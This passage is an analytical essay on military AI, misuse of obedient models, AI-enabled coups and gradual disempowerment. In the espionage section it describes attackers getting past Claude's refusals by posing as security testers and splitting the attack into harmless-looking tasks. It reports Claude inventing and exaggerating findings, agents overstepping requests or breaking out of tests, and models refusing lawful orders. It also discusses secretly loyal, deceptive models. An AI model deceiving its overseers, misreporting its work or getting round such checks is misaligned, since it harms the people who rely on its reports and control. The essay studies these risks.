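The best argument for removing the person is the short time available in missile defence. A missile that travels a kilometre a second and comes into view 30 kilometres away arrives in half a minute. If the defender's own missile needs ten seconds to reach it, a person has 20 seconds to decide. That may be enough for one missile, but eight arriving together leave two and a half seconds for each. Navies have had guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically since the 1980s, and Directive 3000.09 exempts some supervised defences of this kind from senior review.

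Jamming is another argument against requiring human approval. A drone that needs permission to attack can't do so once the enemy cuts its radio link, so an army that insists on approval may lose drones, and then soldiers, to an army that doesn't.

People under this kind of pressure also make terrible mistakes. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard, because they thought it was a fighter descending towards them. The ship's system had correctly recorded it climbing, so human approval made things worse. In 2003, by contrast, an American Patriot battery's software mistook a British Tornado for a missile, and the crew accepted this and fired, killing two airmen.

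The argument is much weaker for attacks on things that stay still. An ammunition depot will still be there in an hour, so an army gains little by striking it without a careful review. Even with the rocket launchers, someone usually has a few minutes to review the strike. Armies that measure themselves by targets struck per day still feel pressure to hurry, because any review looks like a delay.

### Escalation that nobody chose

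Automatic defence becomes dangerous when it can start a war. Suppose that two hostile states each have software that responds to attacks without human approval, and that each system mistakes something harmless for an attack once in a thousand days on average. Over a thirty-day crisis, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 6 per cent. The mistaken system would then launch a real attack, and the other side's software would respond to it. If people checked the alarms and caught half of the false ones, the chance would fall to about 3 per cent, and they could also telephone the other side. A war might be even harder to stop than Knight Capital's faulty trading software, because people would have died on both sides and each would want revenge.

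The clearest example of a person breaking such a chain came in September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system indicated that five American nuclear missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported it as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve many more than five. He was right, but one lucky case doesn't show how often officers in his position would be right.

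In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country gave up much by agreeing, since neither wants a machine to launch its missiles, and the statement includes no means of verification. It also covers only the decision, not the information behind it. A president with ten minutes to decide depends on what the warning system and his advisers show him, and software could shape most of that even if he alone gives the order.

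### The talks in Geneva

Most states want binding rules on autonomous weapons generally. On 4 September 2026 the CCW's experts adopted by consensus a report that includes a description of these weapons. The chair explained how to read the description in the last session before adoption, according to a UN transcript produced by speech-recognition software. On the chair's reading, a weapon is classified by what it can do, whatever its designers intended. Officers who pick out a particular enemy formation have chosen the targets, but if they specify a category, such as rocket launchers, and the weapon identifies which objects belong to it, the weapon counts as autonomous.

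This leaves out the kind of targeting the Israeli officers described. The earlier draft covers weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, so a system that only produces a list for someone to approve would fall outside it, even if approval takes only 20 seconds. The GDPR's guidance does not count a manager's token gesture as human involvement, but nothing in the draft clearly excludes an officer's.

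The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) objects to different gaps in a July version. That version no longer limited the weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. This matters because a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be full of civilians by the time a weapon finds it. The version also did not ban weapons that target people, although a machine may not recognise that a soldier is wounded or surrendering.

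The final text went further in the other direction. The UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, also an automatic transcript, records Austria's complaint at a September meeting that a few delegations had forced late deletions of important paragraphs. Russia wanted each state to decide how it exercises control. Turkey had already recorded its view that the text does not require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

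The convention's review conference ended on 21 November. Farge reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. Any of the 128 parties can block a decision. The parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the experts will also recommend whether it should be binding. Some supporters of binding rules want a treaty outside the convention, where no single state has a veto. That could produce stricter rules sooner, but probably without the states that make most of the weapons.

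### The Pentagon and Anthropic

While the diplomats argued, the Pentagon was in a dispute with one of its suppliers, Anthropic. It wanted to use the company's Claude models for "all lawful uses", but according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*, Anthropic objected to two, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Negotiations failed, and in March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which allowed the department to keep the company's products out of military contracts.

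Anthropic challenged both designations. In August a federal judge in California struck down one as unlawful and as retaliation for the company's public statements (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The second designation was made under a law with a broader definition of risk, and the majority held that this law requires no bad intent by the supplier. The judges attributed the order to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, 2026). Anthropic has contested the ruling, and the Pentagon told MeriTalk that it had stopped using the company's products.

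The main issue in the case was whether the model would obey. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) lists the evidence that persuaded the court. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, Anthropic had claimed that a possible operation would break its terms of use, and the Department of War feared that people would die if a model refused to cooperate during fighting. That fear is reasonable. An officer who relies on a model to sort incoming missiles can't have it stop partway through, and few people would want a private company to decide which lawful operations their elected government may carry out.

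Anthropic argues that "lawful" excludes very little here. Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons after review, a defence secretary can rewrite it, and the Geneva talks have produced nothing binding. A supplier's contract was therefore one of the few firm limits available, and it applied before anyone was under fire. But it was fragile, because it binds an army only until another company offers a comparable model without the condition.

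## Misuse and concentration of power when models obey

The Pentagon complained that Anthropic's model might refuse an order. Even if every user had a truly obedient model, there might be risks besides misuse, which is harm that a user intends and the model helps cause.

### The reduction claim

The claim is that if a model has no aims of its own and does what it is told, the remaining risk comes from what its users want to do with it. It depends on four premises about the model and the user.

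| Premise | Evidence against it | Harm that the claim misses if the premise is false |
|---|---|---|
| The model really obeys | Coding agents overstep requests, and some agents have broken out of tests | Harm that the user forbade |
| The user understands what she is asking for | Plans are often too long to check, and "raise sales" can mean several things | Harm she would have refused if she had foreseen it |
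| Her goals are stable | Flattery and persuasion shift opinions, though nobody has tracked users' goals for long enough to see whether these shift too | Harm in pursuit of aims she picked up from the model |
| She really decides | Professional testers approved 86 per cent of planted dangerous commands | Harm she had the power to stop |

The fourth premise is the weakest, and the third is the hardest to judge. For example, the loss-making discount on inner tubes would harm the bicycle shop owner without any misuse.

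A defender could rescue the claim by counting her carelessness as part of what she "wants". In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) criticise a similar move in an argument that often appears in the press. In their reconstruction, the argument is that AI threatens humanity only in combination with human limitations, such as recklessness, ignorance or malice. Society already has good reason to reduce those limitations, and doing so would also reduce the danger, so it needn't spend much on scenarios in which machines take over.

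They reply that human frailty may not be behind every such risk, and they doubt that people can overcome their limitations well enough. If the defender also counts every careless act of delegation to an AI as frailty, the premise about frailty becomes true of any harm from any technology and no longer helps anyone decide what to do. The reduction claim has the same weakness. It is informative only if "what users want" means what users actually intend, and then all four premises have to hold.

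Even if they hold, the claim identifies the kind of risk that remains but not its size. Societies have always had to deal with people who want bad things, which makes misuse sound manageable, but they have partly relied on such people usually needing help.

### The help that people could refuse

Suppose the bicycle shop owner wants two hundred fake negative reviews of the shop across town. If she wrote them herself, she would probably get bored after ten. If she asked her mechanic, he might refuse, or tell the other shop. An obedient model would write all two hundred in a few minutes without alerting anyone.

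The effect is larger for crimes that need more people. Suppose a plot needs n helpers, and each independently has a chance p of refusing and raising the alarm. The chance that none of them does is

(1 − p)^n.

If p, the chance that any one helper stops the plot, is 5 per cent, a plot with 100 helpers has a 0.6 per cent chance of getting past all of them. If obedient models do 90 of the jobs, only 10 people are left who might stop it, and the chance rises to 60 per cent. Human helpers aren't independent, because plotters choose people they trust and frightened people stay silent together, so large plots succeed more often than the formula suggests. Copies of one model are even less independent, because a model that is willing to do one of the 90 jobs will probably do all of them.

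Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, applies this reasoning to the seizure of whole countries. It cites historical evidence that officials, soldiers and employees have often refused to cooperate. Soldiers have declined to join coups, company whistleblowers have made misconduct riskier, and even dictators have needed the support of their armies. In the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, two senior American officials left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. A third official carried out the order, but the refusals added to a scandal that ended Nixon's presidency ten months later.

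The same report's examples of past coups complicate the argument. Ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Sixty overthrew the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and 150 overthrew the president of Gabon in the same decade. A few willing people can therefore be enough to seize power, as long as everyone else stays out of the way. Forethought lists reasons they might, including fear of bloodshed, political pressure and not knowing what is happening until it is too late.

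The need for willing helpers is a stronger check on keeping power than on seizing it. A new ruler needs people to collect taxes, police the streets and keep the factories running, and those people can strike or work slowly. Obedient machines could do that work, and armed machines could also be under orders not to intervene during the coup.

### Three ways to an AI-enabled coup

Forethought considers AI that is better than the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. Forethought judged such AI to be far beyond what existed in April 2025 but plausible within five or ten years. Its report describes three developments that would make a coup easier.

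| Development | How it helps | Whom the model obeys |
|---|---|---|
| Singular loyalty | AI systems replace soldiers or civil servants and openly put a leader's orders first | Its official superior, possibly even against the law |
| Secret loyalty | Somebody, most likely the head of an AI company, builds models that seem to serve an institution but serve him | A person its users don't know about |
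| Exclusive access | A few executives or officials keep the strongest models for themselves | Those few people |

The second row shows that the reduction claim, that the remaining risk is what "the user" wants, is ambiguous about which user is meant. If an army buys a system that is secretly loyal to the executive who built it, the model is disobedient to the army but perfectly obedient to the executive.

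Secret loyalty could also spread without any other human knowing. An executive who has replaced his researchers with obedient models could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would do the same to its successors, including the models that design military equipment. Researchers have already trained models to hide their intentions, but Forethought describes the deception so far as basic and easy to discover.

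From there, the routes to power differ. A head of state could insist that military robots obey him because he is commander-in-chief, then order them to surround parliament. Someone with much better hacking tools than everyone else could take over or disable an army's robots. A company that had automated its factories could secretly build its own drones. Or a leader could use AI to win elections, find gaps in the constitution and gradually remove the limits on his office. Forethought cites Venezuela, Hungary and Poland as fairly mature democracies where leaders have done something similar without AI.

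Exclusive access matters more if AI research speeds up. Davidson estimates a 40 per cent chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone would produce three years' worth of progress at recent rates. In that case, a company four months ahead would have a huge advantage. This is one researcher's forecast, and by the time anyone can check it, it will be almost too late to use.

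There are reasons to be sceptical. Forethought cites more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but few were in mature democracies, and the scenarios for such countries are invented illustrations. Armies are also cautious about fully autonomous weapons. Forethought replies that fear of falling behind a rival will overcome some of that caution, and that controlling part of an army may be enough for a coup.

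Another objection is that a machine able to seize a country, and willing to hand it to the person who asked, would be remarkably well aligned. A would-be dictator couldn't count on that. He couldn't easily use people to keep the machines in check, so he would have to trust them completely. His attempt would therefore give a model with its own aims an excellent opportunity to pursue them. Forethought accepts a version of this objection and expects that a coup with deceptive AI might succeed until the AI took power for itself. The reduction claim therefore separates human and machine takeovers too neatly, since the first could lead to the second.

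Current practice is far from these scenarios. A government that wanted to turn its army on its own citizens would still need many officers and soldiers to cooperate, and that check would largely remain until machines also did the soldiers' work, such as driving tanks.

Surveillance is a much more immediate risk. A state that wanted to watch its dissidents once needed many informers and clerks. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) summarises misuse tied to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen that Anthropic says it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including state surveillance and weapons software.

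### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-documented harmful composite so far is a spying operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

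| Component | The people | Claude and the software around it |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Chose the targets | None of its own |
| Situational awareness | Read the model's reports | Mapped the targets' networks and sorted stolen data by its value |
| Planning | Approved each move to a more serious stage | Found weaknesses and worked out how to use them |
| Implementation | Very little | Broke in, tested stolen passwords and copied data |
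| Persistence | Started the campaigns | Kept records that let the work resume after interruptions, over several days |

Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, the model spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing to exploit it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, the model spent two to six hours in a stolen database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes approving what to copy. AI News reports four to six human decisions per campaign.

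These reviews were probably more careful than the shop owner's reviews of her agent's requests. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. They also made the most important decisions, such as whom to attack and what to steal. This makes the campaign a fairly clear case of misuse, in which the harm came from what people wanted.

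Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, but the attackers got round this by claiming to work for cybersecurity firms that were testing their clients' defences. They also divided the attack into small technical jobs, each of which looked legitimate on its own. The software around the model held the whole plan, so Claude helped with an attack that nobody had described to it.

Outsiders doubted parts of Anthropic's account. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*, which draws on reporting by Ars Technica, the security entrepreneur Dan Tentler wanted to see logs and asked why attackers got such good results when ordinary users struggle with the same models. Bob Rudis of the security firm GreyNoise accepted that AI speeds up the work for a tiny fraction of attackers, but thought the campaign mostly showed trends experts had known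 about for years. PC Gamer noted that the full report applies the 80 to 90 per cent figure to tactical operations, while Anthropic's website applies it to the whole campaign.

The difference between those two figures matters because choosing the targets, which may be the most important part of the campaign, is not a tactical operation. Anthropic is also judging its own product from records that outsiders can't inspect, and a dramatic story has commercial value for it. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, attributes the campaign slightly more cautiously, to a group with a "likely China nexus". The general division of work is believable because it resembles how programmers already use coding agents, but the exact share deserves little weight.

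### Beginners and experts

A model can give its user knowledge and operate a computer, but it can't handle a pipette. This may be why the evidence about biology looks different. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, reports a randomised trial in which 153 beginners attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus. Of those who could use AI models, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those who had only the internet.

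The comparison is four people against five, so the trial doesn't show that the models made anyone worse. The group with models did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, which is consistent with modest help or with none. The result is reassuring about beginners using models from mid-2025, because most beginners in the trial failed with or without AI. It doesn't show what newer models can do, or how much a model would help a trained biologist, who already has the practical skills the beginners lacked.

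The evidence on skilled users comes mainly from hacking. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking group that attacked more than 20 organisations, many of them connected with Ukraine's government or its drone industry. The group's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it went undetected. The group already had custom tools, and Anthropic thinks AI mostly made the group faster. The person involved mainly adjusted the agents' instructions.

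Anthropic also reports that criminals without government backing now run operations that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. In one theft, AI agents did nearly all the work of extracting login credentials for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. The user's contribution to a composite is orchestration, meaning the organisation of models into a larger operation. An analysis of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 concludes that the most dangerous users now stand out by how well they do this rather than by technical skill.

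Anthropic chose the most notable of these cases, says they aren't typical, and knows only about the people it caught. Unlike the biology trial, it has no comparison group, so it can't measure how much AI helped them. The cases and the trial are still compatible, because an obedient model seems to help most when its user knows what to ask for and software can carry out the rest.

Anthropic has acted on biology without waiting for better evidence. WDBO, a Florida radio station, reports that the company blocked research that could have led to biological weapons, and that its latest models have stronger restrictions on research with both peaceful and military uses. The restrictions will sometimes stop honest biologists, so the company must think the risk from trained users is serious enough to justify them.

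### Models that refuse

The most direct answer to misuse is to train models to refuse harmful requests. The main weakness, as the 2025 campaign shows, is that a model judges the request in front of it and can't easily check who is asking or why. Anthropic eventually detected the sustained attack through monitoring and banned the accounts. Forethought recommends that companies record and review activity over many sessions, because a harmful step can look legitimate on its own. Some steps towards a coup look like ordinary lobbying, and finding a security flaw is the first step in both repairing and exploiting it.

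Monitoring works only if whoever does it is independent of the user. Anthropic would readily ban a foreign spy, but an AI company's employees might find it harder to investigate their own chief executive. A model that users download and run on their own computers has no such monitoring.

Another proposal is law-following AI, which would obey its user only within the law. One advantage is that legislators and courts, not an AI company, would set the limit. It would also reproduce part of the old check on power, since soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly illegal orders. Forethought adds a more speculative rule that autonomous weapons could never fire on their own country's citizens.

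A requirement to obey the law is hard to specify. Forethought imagines military robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no rule for when the two conflict. Even with such a rule, somebody has to interpret the law, and each obvious choice of interpreter creates a problem.

| Who interprets the law for the model | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Whoever wrote the rules, by what they meant | They may have had intentions that nobody else could see in the text |
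| A committee or court, whose judgement the model predicts and follows | The committee itself could order a coup, and the machines would obey |
| The model, by its own reading of the text | Someone may find a loophole that no human officer would have taken seriously |

A leader could also deceive the model about recent events, or use a stronger model to search for legal arguments that the first model would accept. Forethought's most confident recommendation is to test models in advance on a very large number of unusual cases. This doesn't help if the leader can change the law first. And as the dispute with the Pentagon showed, many people may want a model to refuse an order even when it is lawful.

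A third answer is to limit who may direct strong models. Having fewer users lowers the risk from a dangerous virus, since any one of them could release it, but raises the risk of a coup, because the few would face no equally well-equipped opponents. Forethought proposes sharing skills such as strategy and persuasion with the public where possible, and giving more dangerous ones to several independent groups, such as auditors, company boards and legislators from different parties. It also proposes buying autonomous weapons from several suppliers and splitting control over them, either by putting large groups of them under different officers or by requiring several people's approval.

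All three answers have the same drawback. A model that refuses an order, or waits for a second person's approval, doesn't simply obey the person giving the order. It will sometimes refuse wrongly, which would irritate a shop owner but could be fatal for a ship's crew under missile attack. Its behaviour also depends partly on rules that someone else wrote, so whoever writes them has power over every user.

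The rules also bring back part of the problem that obedience was supposed to remove. Forethought wants models that work on AI research to refuse to help anyone remove security measures or insert secret loyalties. This is sensible, because otherwise an executive could order the models to remove the other rules. But a model that refuses to help change the next model's limits is doing something close to protecting its own objectives, which Carlsmith lists among the instrumental goals that make AI dangerous.

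The difference between declining and resisting separates the two. A general can still dismiss a soldier who refuses to fire on a crowd, but a soldier who arrests the general has taken some power for himself. A model that only declines can still be wrong, but people can switch it off, retrain it or do the job themselves. Forethought also suggests giving autonomous weapons an off-switch that runs on ordinary, fixed software and doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

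### Which design is safer, and for whom

No one has measured these risks against each other, so the following comparison is a rough judgement.

| Design | Harm by ordinary users | Seizure of power by leaders | The model acting against its users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys anyone | High, because every user can direct it | Moderate, because opponents have it too | Low, if it really obeys |
| Obeys a few people | Low | High | Low, if it really obeys |
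| Declines illegal or clearly harmful orders but accepts being switched off | Lower, though users can deceive it | Lower, if leaders can't remove the rules | Slightly higher |
| Takes action of its own to prevent harm | Low, if its judgement is good | Low, if its judgement is good | High, if its judgement is bad |

For today's models, ordinary misuse is the larger risk, and the third design is the best answer to it. The bicycle shop owner is much more likely to lose her customers' data to a composite like the one in 2025 than to live through an AI-enabled coup. A model that refuses to write malicious software barely limits her, since she has no use for any, and it makes her a little safer.

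If armies and governments replace most of their people with machines, seizure of power becomes the larger risk for citizens, and they benefit more from machines that can refuse orders. Officers may disagree, since a refusal could lose them a battle. The two interests conflict least if the rules depend on where a system operates, so that a ship's missile defence fires when ordered but a robot on a city street refuses to fire on citizens. A general staff that wanted one obedient system for both jobs would be asking the public to trust it not to use that system against them.

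Refusals make the least difference for the man who follows his model's advice each morning. He intends no harm and asks for nothing illegal, so a model that refuses only harmful orders will answer him as an obedient one would.

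## Harms that no single user intends

Refusing harmful requests does little to prevent harm that comes from many harmless requests combined. Even if every model is obedient, and every user understands what she is asking for and gets it, the results can add up to something nobody chose, because each request changes the conditions for everyone else.

### Fast systems that react to one another

On 6 May 2010, some 8,000 American shares and funds lost as much as 15 per cent of their value within minutes and then recovered, according to Euromoney's *Securities trading*. Regulators traced the crash to an order from a fund company, which Mother Jones' *What caused flash crash* (2010) identifies as Waddell & Reed of Kansas. To protect itself against a falling market, the company set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, whose price follows an index of large American companies. The program set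 its selling rate at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

Some of the buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose software usually holds a contract very briefly. Too few other buyers appeared, so these programs repeatedly sold the contracts to each other. This raised the trading volume, which made the fund company's program sell faster.

A simplified calculation shows how this can get out of hand. Suppose other trading comes to 50,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands k times, counting the original sale, before it reaches someone who keeps it. The program's sales then settle at

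0.09 × 50,000 / (1 − 0.09k)

contracts a minute. That is about 4,900 if k is 1, and 45,000 if k is 10. If k is above 11, sales never settle and grow every minute until the program has nothing left to sell.

According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the combined selling pushed the futures down about 3 per cent between 2.41 and 2.44 pm. Other firms bought the cheaper futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. At 2.45 an automatic safeguard paused trading in the futures for five seconds, and their price began to recover.

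Euromoney reports that this explanation didn't convince everyone in trading. In 2015 American authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating the same futures by placing large orders he meant to cancel, and he later pleaded guilty. Misuse may therefore have caused some of the crash, though people disagree about how much. The spiral could have happened without bad intentions, since the fund company and the traders all wanted to sell their contracts and succeeded in doing so.

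Regulators responded with circuit breakers. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), exchanges had to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moved 10 per cent within the previous five. Regulators could do this because the exchanges answer to one regulator. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* contrasts such shared arrangements with the open internet, where no central authority governs all the agents that meet.

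Suppose the bicycle shop's pricing agent, which works on the open internet, always prices inner tubes 1 per cent below the shop across town, and that shop's agent does the same in return. If a tube starts at £6 and one agent or the other responds every five minutes, the price falls to about £2.20 after 100 responses, which take a little over eight hours. Each owner only asked to be slightly cheaper than the other. A minimum price protects the owner who sets one, but competition law generally forbids the two owners to agree on one.

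### Many people with the same adviser

Suppose 10,000 shop owners ask a model whether to stock up on electric bicycles, and the model gives bad advice 5 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, about 500 owners get bad advice, and the number is nearly always between 440 and 560. But if they all get the same answer from the same model, there is a 5 per cent chance that all 10,000 get bad advice and a 95 per cent chance that none do.

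Each owner runs the same risk in both cases, so none of them has a reason to worry about the difference. But 500 shops with too many electric bicycles can sell the extras to the other 9,500, which is impossible when all 10,000 have too many.

The errors needn't coincide completely for this to matter. If p is the chance of bad advice and ρ is the correlation between any two owners' errors, the standard deviation of the share who get it is, for a large number of owners, approximately

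√(ρ × p × (1 − p)).

If each of 10,000 shops has a 5 per cent chance of error and the correlation between any two shops' errors is only 0.1, the standard deviation of the share of shops in error is about 7 percentage points, or 690 shops. If the errors were independent, it would be 22 shops.

Using a different company's model may not help much. All 11 models that Trabelsi and colleagues tested leaned towards recommending AI, and Claude Code chose the same payment company every time in Amplifying's tests. These studies measured recommendations, not how often bad advice coincides in practice. World Commerce Review's *AI and systemic risk* lists similar dangers for finance. False information from AI could lead many people into bad decisions and unsettle markets, and systems that rely on past data may take too much risk because they handle rare events badly.

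Sound advice can also fail because everyone follows it. A model might tell a shop owner to advertise winter tyres in the first week of October, when advertising is cheap. She does well if she is the only one who gets this advice, but if every shop owner gets it, advertising that week is no longer cheap.

### Institutions that stop needing people

The price war and the electric bicycles would end once the owners noticed their losses. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slower process that could weaken people's ability to correct anything. Their argument has six premises:

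1. Large systems such as the economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems in line deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI does that work and thinking, people lose influence of both kinds, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
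4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so drift in one can make the others worse.
6. If several drift together, people may lose the power to command resources or influence events, and perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Shops sell what people want largely because people have wages to spend. Governments likewise need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can strike, refuse or leave. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and tend to answer to them less.

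The oil states are good evidence that dependence matters, but weaker evidence that losing it is fatal. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians are careful not to upset them. Votes can evidently protect people whose labour nobody needs, at least while most other people still work.

The fifth premise addresses the hope that the state will look after people whom the economy no longer needs. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on the government for their living, but the government would no longer depend on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues say that this shifts the burden from the economy to the state, which has its own reasons to replace people.

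Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people live well, perhaps better than now, but have little say. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford land, energy or food because AI systems can outbid them. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether today's institutions work well enough for people to notice and correct a gradual loss of influence. If they don't, people have less influence to lose but are also less able to defend it.

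Composites could be an early stage of this. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with human-AI teams before they compete with autonomous agents. If the teams win because they are faster, but their work reflects their members' values less well, important work will drift away from those values even though a person nominally directs all of it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes someone whose assistant first keeps the diary, then drafts the emails and finally suggests the goals, until the person only approves its plans. The man who asks his model what to do each morning is already close to this. If millions of voters and managers lived as he does, the human influence in the second premise would mostly be the models' influence, even if people still held every job.

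### Ownership and good advice

One objection is that people would still own the machines and could ask them for warnings. In the Alignment Forum discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a commenter argued that if AI advisers really served their individual users, those users would ask where things were heading and change course if the answer was bad. Shareholders and ministers would be especially keen to know whether they were about to lose power. The commenter expected some people to seize power from others, but didn't expect everyone to lose it.

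Others replied that organisations deploy most AI systems, and that even chief executives and prime ministers partly serve the institutions they lead. One of the paper's co-authors accepted that good advisers might be enough, depending on how hard it is for people to coordinate, which seems to be the crux. The shop owner could believe her agent's warning that the price war will ruin both shops and still be unable to stop, because her rival has to stop too.

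Ownership may not last, either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position but still lost power to entrepreneurs. But that power passed to other people, so the example is weak evidence that power would pass to no one.

### Institutions that fight back

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this one include feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process down. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements, resist and change the rules. He thinks a society is unlikely to slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition, and that the process may branch or reverse.

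Small examples of these rules already exist, including California's law against dismissal by software, but the EU postponed its own rules before they took effect. Kulveit and colleagues also expect rules that give up a lot of economic value to create strong incentives to evade them, and countries that adopt such rules alone may fall behind. If Jedlička is right, a smooth, unnoticed decline is less likely, but that isn't especially reassuring, since he expects major conflict, possibly before the technology arrives.

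### Slow change

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did. In a guide to their 2025 essay, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they argue that a new AI ability affects society only after companies build products, people learn to use them, and organisations and laws change. These steps give society many chances to intervene, and better models can't remove most of the obstacles. For example, nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used them on any given day.

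The two made a related case in 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They cite the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees with them about jobs because American growth has been average, unemployment is below 5 per cent, and employment and wages are rising even in jobs that seemed easy to automate. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their original essay's claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. A later reply, *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it isn't an argument against the essay.

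Adoption can be fast where conditions suit it. He and colleagues studied a software company that was unusually keen on AI, where machine review went from unusual to standard in little more than a year. Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI wouldn't do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, a model outdid professional fundraisers, which is some evidence against this prediction, although giving away pence from a bonus is a very mild sacrifice.

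Slow change is a weaker objection to gradual disempowerment than to a sudden takeover, because Kulveit and colleagues already assume that change is gradual. Slow change helps only if people use the extra time. Narayanan and Kapoor want them to use it to make society more resilient, but admit that the United States isn't good at the ordinary policymaking this requires. They also accept that their thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

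### Power-seeking without a planner

Carlsmith's argument concerns a system that plans and can see how power would help it. A market doesn't plan, but firms that reinvest, take customers from rivals and persuade governments to leave them alone tend to grow while others shrink, so the survivors behave much as if the market sought power. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence policy and public attitudes.

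Resistance to correction can arise in the same way. Suppose the town council wants to stop shops changing their prices overnight, and each of 300 shop owners asks her model for a polite letter explaining why her shop should be exempt. The council receives 300 well-argued letters that look like an organised campaign, although nobody organised one. Each model obeys its owner, but nobody controls the models' combined effect. Any owner can stop her own agent by closing her laptop, but she will then lose customers to shops whose agents are still running.

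A market is easier to correct than a hostile planner in that it can't pretend to cooperate while waiting for a better moment, although firms within it can. Circuit breakers, for example, work even though every trader knows about them. But regulators can't negotiate with a market or put it in prison, and if one firm gives up, another takes its place.

A state is closer to Carlsmith's planner because it has officials who plan, keep secrets and punish opponents. People have been able to correct states partly because soldiers and clerks could refuse to cooperate. If models do that work, a government can resist correction on purpose, and a leader who wants to change course may face models in every department that have orders to protect its budget. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* calls nations and ideologies "superagents" that are easier to summon than to control. The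 comparison is useful if it isn't taken to mean that a nation has a mind of its own.

### Signs that it is happening

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not notice small losses of control until they have given up their authority, and suggests looking for trends. Kulveit and colleagues propose several measures, most of which could change for innocent reasons too.

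| What to measure | What would suggest disempowerment | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of national income | A long fall well below 60 per cent | Monopolies, or people living more on investments |
| Companies' decisions | AI makes most major decisions and spends money unsupervised | People set the limits and can easily reverse the decisions |
| Culture | AI creates most of what people read and watch | People direct the AI and choose what they like |
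| Law | Nobody can follow new laws without AI | Laws were already getting longer |
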